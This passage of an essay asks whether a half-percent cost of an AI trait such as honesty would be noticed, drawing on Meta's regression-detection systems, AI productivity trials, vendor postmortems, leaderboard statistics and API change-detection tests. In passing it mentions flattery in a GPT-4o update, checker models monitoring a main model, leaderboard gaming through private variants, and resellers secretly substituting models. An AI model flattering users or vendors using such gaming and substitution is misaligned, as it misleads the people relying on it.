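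ServiceLab looks for regressions as small as 0.01% on FrontFaaS. It repeats each test 25 times by default and replays only the kinds of request a code change is likely to affect. Testing every change would cost too much, so it tests only the 23% that touch the most heavily used code.

Over about five years, ServiceLab flagged 5,560 FrontFaaS changes. Developers confirmed 3,173 of them as regressions, rejected 823 as false alarms and gave no clear answer on the rest. About 21% of the changes with a clear answer were false alarms. The median confirmed regression was 0.14%. Regressions smaller than 1% would have added up to an estimated 545% of the platform's computing, or more than two million machines, if nobody had found and fixed them later.

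ServiceLab also misses regressions. Monitoring after release traced another 2,038 to changes it had not flagged, which implies a miss rate of about 32%. In one case, a change to an advertising service raised its computing needs by 0.62%, above that service's threshold of 0.5%. ServiceLab missed it because the change affected only a new kind of request, which the recorded traffic did not include.

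Most services aren't tested for anything as small as half a percent. Among 413 other uses of ServiceLab with a percentage threshold, the median threshold was 5%, and only 23% were below 1%. Meta's platform for running machine-learning models also uses 5%. Strict thresholds require many repeated tests, which Meta reserves mainly for its largest services.

### Watching the live system

FBDetect, the other system, monitors software after release. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that it tracks about 800,000 measurements over time, such as processor use, memory and error rates, and can catch a regression of 0.005%. It has no old version running alongside the new one, so it compares measurements before and after each change.

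FBDetect's main technique is to measure how much of a service's processor time goes to each *subroutine*, a block of code that does a particular job. At regular intervals, it takes a snapshot of which subroutines each server is running. If a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 snapshots, it accounts for about 8% of processor time, including the time of any subroutines it calls.

Suppose a subroutine uses 0.1% of a service's processor time. If a code change to the subroutine adds only 0.005% to the service's total, the subroutine's own processor time still rises by 5%.

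Taking snapshots on many servers makes this rise detectable. FrontFaaS provides one snapshot per server per minute, or about 120 million in the four-hour window that FBDetect examines. The subroutine would appear in about 120,000 of them before the change and about 126,000 after it. If the snapshots were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 350 (one standard error), and the increase of 6,000 is about 17 times that.

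Yoon and colleagues estimate that their techniques reduce the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In a simulation, they needed data from 50 million servers to detect a 0.005% regression in a service's total processor use, but only 50,000 when they looked at one subroutine.

Smaller services can use the method too. Meta's billing service runs on only 16 servers, but FBDetect takes a snapshot of each one every second. With a day of data after a change, it can detect a 0.5% regression, the same size as the one in the running example.

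The live measurements contain many false signals. In one month, FBDetect found 3.96 million apparent shifts on FrontFaaS. Most came from temporary events such as server failures and bursts of traffic, and a filter that checks whether a shift goes away by itself removed 99.7% of them. Other filters remove daily and weekly cycles, merge reports with the same cause, and discard shifts that appear only because programmers moved code from one subroutine to another.

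Developers received 217 reports that month and gave a clear verdict on 70, judging 49 to be true regressions and 21 (30%) to be false alarms. Most of the false alarms were caused by moved code that the filter had missed. The smallest confirmed regression was 0.005%, and false alarms were no more common among reports of tiny regressions than among reports of larger ones.

To find the cause of a regression, FBDetect lists the changes that Meta deployed just before the regression began. It ranks them by whether they affect the subroutine with the regression, whether their descriptions resemble the problem, and how well the timing fits. FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and in 71 of those the real cause was among its top three suggestions.

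| On FrontFaaS | ServiceLab | FBDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest regression it looks for | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Median confirmed regression | 0.14% | 0.048% |
| False alarms, where developers gave a verdict | 21% | 30% |
| Estimated saving | over 2 million machines in five years, from regressions below 1% | over half a million servers a year |

These figures come from the engineers who built the systems, and the savings are estimates of waste that never happened. Even if those estimates are several times too high, the confirmed cases show that a company can detect regressions a hundred times smaller than half a percent.

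But FBDetect's snapshots measure each subroutine's share of the total. If a change made every subroutine 0.5% slower, the shares would stay the same and the snapshots would not show the slowdown. FBDetect would have to rely on cruder measurements, such as the most traffic a server can handle, for which its threshold is 5%. ServiceLab could still find the slowdown by comparing total computing use, because it can run the same program with and without the change.

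### Itemised and entangled overhead

A developer may be able to find the overhead of an AI trait in a similar way, depending on how the trait is built in. The overhead is *itemised* if the trait uses resources that the developer can count separately, and *entangled* if it doesn't.

A written instruction is the clearest example of a computing cost that can be itemised. Suppose a developer adds a 500-token instruction not to deceive anyone, and the rest of a request averages 100,000 tokens, including everything the model reads and writes. The instruction adds 0.5% to the number of tokens, which the developer can calculate from the length of the text without an experiment.

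The instruction's share of the cost may differ from its share of the tokens, because a model usually needs more resources to write a token than to read one. Suppose the model reads 95,000 of the other 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. The rest of the request then costs the same as reading 120,000 tokens, and the instruction adds 0.42%. If the developer stores the model's processing of the instruction and reuses it at a tenth of the cost, the overhead falls to 0.04%. These prices are illustrative, but a developer would know its actual prices.

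The instruction might also make answers longer. To measure this, the developer can leave the instruction out of some requests at random. If the standard deviation of answer length equals the average, detecting a 0.5% increase takes

n = 16 × (1 / 0.005)² = 640,000 requests per arm

That is about a nineteenth of the 12 million users per arm in the subscription test, and each user can send many requests.

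Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so extra reasoning can be just as easy to count. If a model checks its own honesty in a marked passage that takes 50 tokens for every 10,000 others, the overhead is 0.5%. The count is no longer exact if the check is scattered through the reasoning, because someone has to decide which words belong to it.

A developer might instead use a separate model to check the main one. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A checker with 1 billion parameters that reads everything a 200-billion-parameter model reads and writes therefore adds about 0.5% to the computation. If the checker runs on its own machines, its cost appears separately on the bill.

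The developer could also train the same honesty into the model's weights, the numerical values of its parameters. The arithmetic for each token is the same whatever those values are, so the trait adds nothing visible to the cost of a token. The overhead could instead be in the model's size, if it needs 70 billion parameters to do what a lean variant could do with 69.65 billion. Nothing identifies the extra 350 million parameters as the ones used for honesty, and the trait is unlikely to occupy a separate part of the model. If every part is slightly larger, each keeps roughly the same share of the computing, and a tool like FBDetect would find nothing unusual.

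The developer also cannot delete the trait the way it could delete an instruction. It would have to train a variant without the trait, and chance differences between training runs would again complicate the comparison.

A value can also move from one category to the other. A developer could train a model to behave as the 500-token instruction requires and then remove the instruction. This would eliminate the itemised cost of processing the instruction, but the training might introduce an entangled cost.

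Meta ran into a milder version of the problem when it extended its monitoring tools to training machine-learning models. In *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) report that repeated tests usually cost too much because the specialised chips are expensive and scarce. A change to PyTorch, the software that turns a description of a model into a runnable program, can also slow training without making any one subroutine use more computing resources. Users, rather than the monitoring tools, had reported most of the 16 PyTorch regressions the researchers examined.

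Meta's solution was to run small benchmarks continuously and use FBDetect to look for shifts in the results. ServiceLab then repeatedly narrows down the list of suspected changes until it finds the cause. In one case, this took 25 tests and 4.5 hours, starting from 11,769 suspected changes. The method works because engineers can test the software with and without a particular change, which they can't do with a disposition spread through a model's weights. The only slowdown whose size Wang and colleagues give was 5%, which is also much larger than the one in the running example.

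### Why a known cost may stay

Developers sometimes release performance regressions despite being warned about them. Wang and colleagues examined 486 code changes that both ServiceLab and FBDetect had flagged. In 482 cases, developers had ignored ServiceLab's warning and released the change. Of those warnings, 262 identified true regressions and 220 were false alarms. The sample excludes changes that developers fully fixed before release, so it can't show how often they ignore warnings in general.

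FrontFaaS had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect had detected two of them in advance, but developers did not act in time.

Developers may also accept a higher computing cost to get something they want, such as a new feature. ServiceLab lets them mark such a regression as "expected", and Chow and colleagues count these cases as correct detections.

In other cases, developers reduce the resources that a feature uses. One change raised the memory use of a ranking service by 50%, far more than its developer had expected. The developer withdrew the change and found a way to leave out the parts that the service didn't use. An AI developer could likewise shorten a 500-token instruction to 200 tokens, which would keep the value and reduce the overhead to 0.2%.

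An owner that wants to make money has reason to remove a trait only if, over the same period,

saving > cost of finding and removing the trait + value of the trait to the owner

For a small system, the saving may not justify the work. Half a percent of the billing service's 16 servers is less than a tenth of one server. A company that spends $1 million a year on computing would save $5,000, enough to pay an engineer who costs $200,000 a year for about six working days.

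A frontier developer could save tens of millions of dollars by removing the trait. If the trait comes from an instruction, deleting it takes minutes, so the developer's only reason to keep the trait is its value. Removing an entangled trait could require another training run. The developer could instead wait and leave the trait out of its next model, which might add little to the cost of training, but it still wouldn't know how much it was saving.

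Automation is making smaller savings worth pursuing. Meta (2026) reports that engineers used to either undo the change that caused a regression, which slowed their work, or ignore the regression. An AI system now examines the affected code, drafts a repair and sends it to the original programmer for review. Automated diagnosis can cut an investigation from about ten hours to about 30 minutes. Meta says the wider efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but it doesn't give the AI system's share or say how many of the system's repairs engineers accept.

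If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that reduces the cost of an investigation from $1,000 to $50. Finding a half-percent overhead would then pay for itself within a year on an annual computing bill of $10,000, down from a minimum of $200,000. Fixing the problem and checking the fix would cost extra.

The benefit of a trait such as honesty is often harder to measure than its cost. The cost of an honesty instruction can be measured by counting tokens. At Anthropic's ratio of $1.82 in revenue for each dollar of compute, a trait that added 0.5% to compute spending would cost about 0.27% of revenue. It would pay for itself if it let the company charge 0.27% more without losing customers. But a ChatGPT experiment with 10% of users in each arm would detect a revenue gain of that size only a little more than half the time. A manager who considered only measured costs and benefits could therefore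 remove a trait that earned more than it cost.

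## Would customers notice it?

A half-percent overhead would make little difference to any one customer. At Anthropic's ratio of compute to revenue, passing on the whole overhead would add about five cents to a $20 monthly subscription. If the developer bought no extra chips, an answer that takes a minute might take 0.3 seconds longer.

A single user could hardly detect a direct loss of half a percentage point by counting failures. Distinguishing a success rate of 79.5% from one of 80% takes about 100,000 tasks with each version, and someone who gives the system 20 tasks a day would need almost 14 years per version. A company with 1,000 employees using the system at that rate could collect the data for both versions in ten days, if it had access to both and recorded whether every task succeeded. Most customers probably rely on impressions.

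### How well users judge the help they get

Users can badly misjudge even whether an AI tool helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

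The tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The programmers' estimate was therefore wrong by 39 percentage points, and they mistook a slowdown for a speedup. Having or lacking an AI tool is a much bigger difference than a half-percent gap between two systems. But the programmers were judging an average from memory, which is harder than comparing two answers side by side. Becker and colleagues also warn that the slowdown may not apply to other kinds of work or later tools.

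The trial itself could not have detected a small effect. Its confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. If that is a 95% interval, the trial could reliably detect only slowdowns of about 25% or more. With the same noise per task, detecting a 0.5% slowdown would take about 480,000 tasks, or nearly a million hours of work. At the $150 an hour the programmers received, that would cost about $144 million.

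In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new programmers. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time. The interval for the new programmers was 24 percentage points wide, even though the trial covered more than 800 tasks.

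METR considers these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they chose. More programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was most likely to help, and METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

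These refusals are also a form of selection. The programmers chose AI because they expected it to help, without waiting for a reliable measurement. A customer might likewise abandon a system over an imagined loss in performance, or keep using one that has become slightly worse.

Surveys are cheaper than trials but no more precise. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers to three questions meant to measure roughly the same thing ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, so the highest was 43% above the lowest. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In the two most extreme cases where METR could inspect the finished work, it concluded that the respondents had overstated the gain.

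### Faults that reached users

Users notice some losses of quality. In early August 2025, some began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs. One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

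The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The other sometimes made a model discard its most probable next token.

At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

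The account doesn't include the drop in success on misrouted requests, but we can set an upper limit on the early loss. If Sonnet 4 normally succeeded on 80% of requests and every misrouted request failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.64 points in the first weeks. A more plausible guess is that misrouted requests succeeded 20 points less often, which would have lowered the overall rate by 0.16 points at first and 3.2 points at the peak. The error therefore probably lowered the success rate by less than half a point while complaints looked normal, and by several times more when they surged.

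Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. Its April report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes to the software around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Another of the changes, on 26 March, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

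The third change resembles the written honesty instruction discussed under computing bills. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. But when engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, six times as large as a half-percent loss. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

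One customer, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, had independently analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Other evidence from users was weaker. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that some users pointed to falling benchmark results, until the researcher Paul Calcraft noted that the results came from different sets of tests. Where the tests overlapped, he saw only small differences.

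In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), neither employees' use nor the main product statistics had shown an immediate problem. The team found several small faults but no single large one. One bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained that tasks took too long, although the delays OpenAI monitored had become shorter over time. The team found a few cases where the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits.

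According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, the investigation missed at least one fault. A security change released on 1 October 2025 caused problems when Codex ran other programs, such as Python. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the fault. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release.

| Fault | Known size | Time until fix or reversal |
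|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% | 30 days |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | "slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limit | 3% drop on one test | 4 days |
| Codex, switching languages | under 0.25% of sessions | not stated |

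How easily users notice a fault depends on its form as well as its size. Users reported the language bug, though it affected fewer than one session in 400, because Korean text stands out in an English answer. A rule against deception might attract similar attention if it caused unexpected refusals. If the same loss appeared as one more ordinary failure in every 200 tasks, users would have little reason to suspect a change. Companies write these accounts only about faults they find, so the list probably leaves out many small losses that nobody noticed.

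### Votes and leaderboards

Comparing two answers side by side should be easier than remembering how well a tool worked last month. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking. In the usual scoring system, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

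A model that wins 50.5% of its contests against another scores about 3.5 points higher. It takes about 78,000 votes between the two models to detect this difference, the same number of flips needed to detect a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time. Votes comparing either model with others also provide some indirect evidence.

A direct loss of half a point would probably have an even smaller effect on votes. Suppose voters choose the successful answer when only one model succeeds, and otherwise choose at random. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would then win only 50.25% of its contests with one that succeeds 79.5% of the time. Detecting this difference would take about 314,000 votes. Detecting the effect of a half-percent compute overhead, which lowers the reference benchmark score by about 0.02 points, would take nearly 200 million.

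Actual datasets are much smaller. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) analysed 57,477 human votes across all the models in a Chatbot Arena dataset. Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In a similar dataset judged by language models, removing nine of 49,938 votes changed the leader.

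An algorithm chose those two votes because removing them would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result shows that the top two models were almost tied, as two variants separated by half a percent would be, but not that the whole ranking was arbitrary. The top place was much harder to change in another dataset, where Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 only after 92 of the 3,355 votes were removed.

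Submission rules can also matter more than a small difference in quality. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good variants, collects 3,000 votes for each and publishes only the best result. Chance alone would typically put the winner's measured win rate 1.4 percentage points above its true rate, nearly three times the half-point advantage of a model that wins 50.5% of the time. "Seed hacking" in the speed contests works the same way. The site could remove the advantage by discarding the private votes and collecting new ones after publication.

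More votes would not help where people prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

### Detecting change without judging quality

A customer can detect a change in a model's behaviour much more easily than a change in its performance. Suppose two variants of a model each answer consistently when a question is repeated, but give different answers to 10% of questions. Each is right on some of those questions, and their overall accuracy differs by half a percentage point. A customer who asked both variants 29 questions would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer, but would need about 31,000 questions to find out which variant is better.

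A provider might save money by secretly *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. Real models' answers vary by chance, so a customer needs a statistical test to detect this. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for customers who use a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send requests to a provider's servers.

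The customer takes about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the API and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. In the study's main experiments, the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, and each answer was at most 50 tokens long. The test counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculates

distance = agreement within A + agreement within B − 2 × agreement between A and B

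Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If both sources serve the same model, answers from A should match answers from B about as often as answers from the same source match each other, and the distance should be near zero. The customer repeats the calculation on samples that all come from the trusted copy to see how large a distance chance can produce.

With 250 answers from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and hidden watermarks. It also detected small amounts of extra training more than half the time, even when the models were trained on code and tested on Wikipedia text. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

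Later methods cost even less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities some APIs return with each token. It sends the letter "x" several times, asking for one token each time, and compares each possible token's average log probability with its earlier average. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the reachable model connections on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities.

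Chauvin and colleagues also tried 100 algebra questions from MMLU, comparing accuracy on each question separately so that a gain on one could not cancel a loss on another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, this method scored 0.878, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues and 0.915 for the probability method. Customers can therefore detect changes well with ordinary benchmark questions if they compare results on each question instead of the total score.

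*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that uses only the model's text, not its probabilities. The method searches for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to give different answers, because a tiny change in the model can then greatly alter what it writes. The paper reports that the method performs comparably to those that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best text-only method.

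Some changes remain hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods could reliably detect when Google's Gemma or a model from the French company Mistral had its weights stored in 8 bits. The test by Gao and colleagues was also poor at detecting 16-bit versions.

Even when a test succeeds, the customer does not learn whether the model became worse, or why. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately treat new hardware, new software and a retrained model alike. Two lean variants trained with different random seeds would also behave differently, so a difference in behaviour is not evidence that one of them carries the trait. These tests are more useful for detecting when a seller has substituted a different model. When *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to unofficial resellers, the method flagged one reseller's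 versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from OpenAI's own. A customer with that result does not need to measure any loss of performance to know that the product is not what the reseller advertised.

### Switching to another model

Customers may also react to a loss without being able to describe it, by using the system less or moving to a rival. OpenAI looked for such reactions in its Codex investigation by training statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the hardware that handled each request, the software version, the time of day and other details. Separate tests had found slight performance problems on some older hardware, and the retention data gave this finding some support, so OpenAI stopped using that hardware. This suggests that many users together can respond to a fairly small difference. But OpenAI gives no figure for the effect, and the comparison was not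 a randomised experiment.

Other customers stay with what they have. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, it added startup notices and a selector for changing it back. Anthropic reports that most users still kept the medium setting, though changing it takes one command. Some may have preferred faster answers. Moving to another supplier takes more work, because a business must adapt its instructions and test the new system. For a customer that spends $100,000 a year, a price difference of half a percent is worth $500, or five hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

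People's statements about how much they value AI are little help in judging whether they would notice differences this small. In METR's survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their entire estimated wage, and METR considers the evidence weak. METR also asked about having AI tools at all, not about choosing between two similar models.

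Sales records show what customers do, but they are noisy too. Economists measure the response to price by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. If demand for a model has an elasticity of −2, a 0.5% price increase reduces use by 1%. If weekly use also varies by 10% for unrelated reasons, detecting that fall takes about 1,570 weeks, or 30 years, at each price. Comparing many customers or models would help only if their use did not rise and fall together.

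A large price change is much easier to study. If halving a model's price doubles its use, the elasticity over that range is −1, and if the demand curve is smooth, a half-percent increase should reduce use by half a percent. But the same sales figures would also fit a market where nobody switches to save less than 5%, so a half-percent increase would have no effect. Distinguishing the two would require data on very small price changes, where the response is hardest to see.

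Customers' response to quality is harder to measure than their response to price, because a new model often differs from the old one in price, speed, style and publicity as well as in how many tasks it completes. Sales figures could show that customers prefer the new model, but not how many customers came or left because of a half-point difference in success rate.

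## What if the mix of tasks keeps changing?

Someone with plenty of data can still misjudge a small performance loss if the work changes between measurements. The *task mix* is the share of each kind of work among people's requests to a system. Suppose a model scores 70 on coding and 50 on writing. With 60% coding and 40% writing, it averages 62. If the mix shifts to 57% and 43%, the average falls to 61.4, though the model is the same. This 0.6-point fall is larger than the half-point direct loss in the running example.

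The size of this *composition effect* is

change in average = change in share × difference between the two scores

which here is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 points. Now suppose a trait lowers both scores by half a point, to 69.5 and 49.5.

| Coding and writing | Lean variant | Variant with the trait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 62.0 | 61.5 | 0.5 |
| 57% and 43% | 61.4 | 60.9 | 0.5 |
| 63% and 37% | 62.6 | 62.1 | 0.5 |

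A developer who tests both variants at the same time on the same tasks finds a loss of 0.5 points whatever the mix. An A/B test has the same advantage, because random assignment gives both arms a similar mix. But a developer who tested the lean variant last quarter, when coding made up 60% of tasks, and tests the one with the trait now may be comparing scores from different mixes. The trait appears to lower the score by 1.1 points if coding has since fallen to 57%, and to raise it by 0.1 if coding has risen to 63%.

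Computing bills are even more sensitive to the mix of tasks. Anthropic (2026) counted the tokens in work-related conversations with Claude and found that building an app takes more than three times as many as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. If the average conversation used as many tokens as the median one, moving fewer than one in 500 conversations from explanations to apps would raise total token use by half a percent.

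### How fast use changes

OpenAI's largest study of ChatGPT covered more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of use and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Even spread over the whole 14 months, the fall in writing averages three points every three and a half months. Gizmodo reports that the work-related share fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27%. That is a faster fall, averaging three points about every two months.

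Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, also shows quick changes. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in late 2025 to 19% three months later, according to The Decoder. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) describes a rise in personal questions about sport, product comparisons and home maintenance, and suggests that later adopters bring a wider range of tasks than early ones. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, coding was over half of Claude use in India but roughly a third worldwide, so rapid growth in one country can change the overall mix even if no individual changes habits. However, in January 2026, Anthropic still found use concentrated in a limited set of tasks, mostly related to coding.

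The mix of tasks also changes in regular cycles. Personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to the June 2026 report. If a model scored 3.5 points higher on work than on personal requests, its average would drop by half a point between Friday and Saturday. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

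A developer can account for daily and weekly cycles by comparing whole weeks, but this doesn't help with tax season or with a trend like the declining share of writing tasks on ChatGPT.

### Holding the mix fixed

If a developer can't run both variants at once, it can *reweight* the results. It measures the new variant's score on each kind of task, then averages those scores, weighting each by that kind's share of last quarter's tasks. In the example, that gives 0.6 × 69.5 + 0.4 × 49.5 = 61.5. Last quarter's average was 62, so the true loss is half a point.

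Anthropic made a similar calculation for autonomy, which it rates from 1 to 5 according to how much Claude decides by itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more for the same kind of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Treating the whole gap as the effect of the product would have overstated that effect by about half.

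The result depends on how finely the developer sorts the tasks. Suppose half the coding tasks are short scripts, on which the model scores 80, and half are repairs to large programs, on which it scores 60. If repairs rise from 50% to 54% of coding, the overall average falls by about half a point. Reweighting by "coding" and "writing" doesn't remove that fall, because the shift happened within coding. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer tasks and have a noisier average. A new kind of task has no earlier share to use as a weight.

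A fixed reference workload avoids most of this. The developer runs every new version on the same set of tasks, much as Meta repeats small benchmarks to find slowdowns in PyTorch. Any change in the average then comes from the version, the test conditions or chance. But the workload gets out of date. Writing made up 36% of ChatGPT's tasks early in OpenAI's study, and a workload fixed at that share would have given writing one and a half times its actual weight by the end. A fixed workload also misses any loss of performance on new kinds of request, as do the recorded requests in Meta's ServiceLab.

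### When the cost itself varies

So far the trait has lowered scores by half a point on every task. Suppose instead that it lowers coding scores by 1.5 points and raises writing scores by 1 point, perhaps because readers prefer a model that admits what it doesn't know. If 60% of tasks are coding and 40% are writing, the average loss is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points. If coding falls to 40%, the loss and the gain cancel, and below 40% the trait raises the average score. That shift of 20 percentage points is as large as the fall in the work-related share of ChatGPT use. Testing both variants at the same time shows which is better for this quarter's tasks, but the other may be better for next year's.

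To see how long such variation can hide an average loss, suppose the trait reduces performance by an average of 0.5% per period, with a standard deviation of 5% between periods, and that one period's result doesn't affect the next. In some periods the variant with the trait does better than the lean variant. After T periods, the accumulated loss is 0.5% × T, while the accumulated noise is typically 5% × √T. The two are equal after 100 periods.

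| Periods | Accumulated cost | Typical accumulated noise | Chance that the variant with the trait is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 46% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 400 | 200% | 100% | 2% |
| 780 | 390% | 140% | 0.3% |

These percentages are sums of small proportional changes, so they can exceed 100%. An accumulated cost of 200% means the variant has shrunk about sevenfold relative to the lean one.

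A test with 80% power needs (2.8 × 5 / 0.5)², or about 780 periods. That takes 196 years if each period is a quarter, or 15 years if each period is a week and conditions change independently from week to week.

More users within each period hardly help. With n users in each arm, the standard error of the average is

√(between-period variance / T + user variance / (n × T))

where the user variance is that of the difference between the two arms. More users shrink only the second term. In the subscription test, 12 million users per arm left a standard error of about 0.18% from differences between users. A hundred times as many would reduce that to 0.018%, but the 5% from the period would stay the same, because it affects everyone who uses the variant. Such variation is *shared noise*. Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, describe the same difference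 in biology. Individual luck changes a population of n by an amount proportional to √n, while a change in conditions affects it in proportion to n. Among a million copies of a system, individual luck would typically add or remove about 1,000, and a 5% swing would add or remove 50,000.

The 5% standard deviation is an assumption, and a large one. In the example with coding and writing, even a 20-point shift in the mix changes the overall performance loss by only half a point. For the mix alone to cause swings of 5 points, the trait might have to lower performance by 25 points on one kind of task and raise it by 25 on another, while their shares typically moved by 10 points. Such a trait would have large effects that almost cancel, rather than a small loss on every task. Other causes could also produce swings, such as a scandal that makes customers value honesty more. With a standard deviation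 of 1% instead of 5%, the test needs only about 31 periods.

Reweighting can achieve that kind of reduction. If 96% of the between-period variance came from the task mix and the developer knew the cost of each kind of task, holding the mix fixed would lower the standard deviation from 5% to 1%. But this makes only the measurement more precise. Each variant's revenue still depends on the work customers bring, so its growth still has a standard deviation of 5%.

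### Selection under changing conditions

Biologists have studied whether natural selection can remove a trait whose harm varies with conditions. In *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment* (2015), Cvijovic, Good and colleagues modelled a new mutation whose effect on survival and reproduction depends on its environment. They found that the mutation's average effect doesn't always determine whether it takes over or dies out, even if conditions change many times first. Across a broad range of cases, selection could not separate mutations that were substantially helpful on average from ones that were substantially harmful. Some mutations that were strongly harmful on average were more likely to take over than mutations that were always neutral or helpful.

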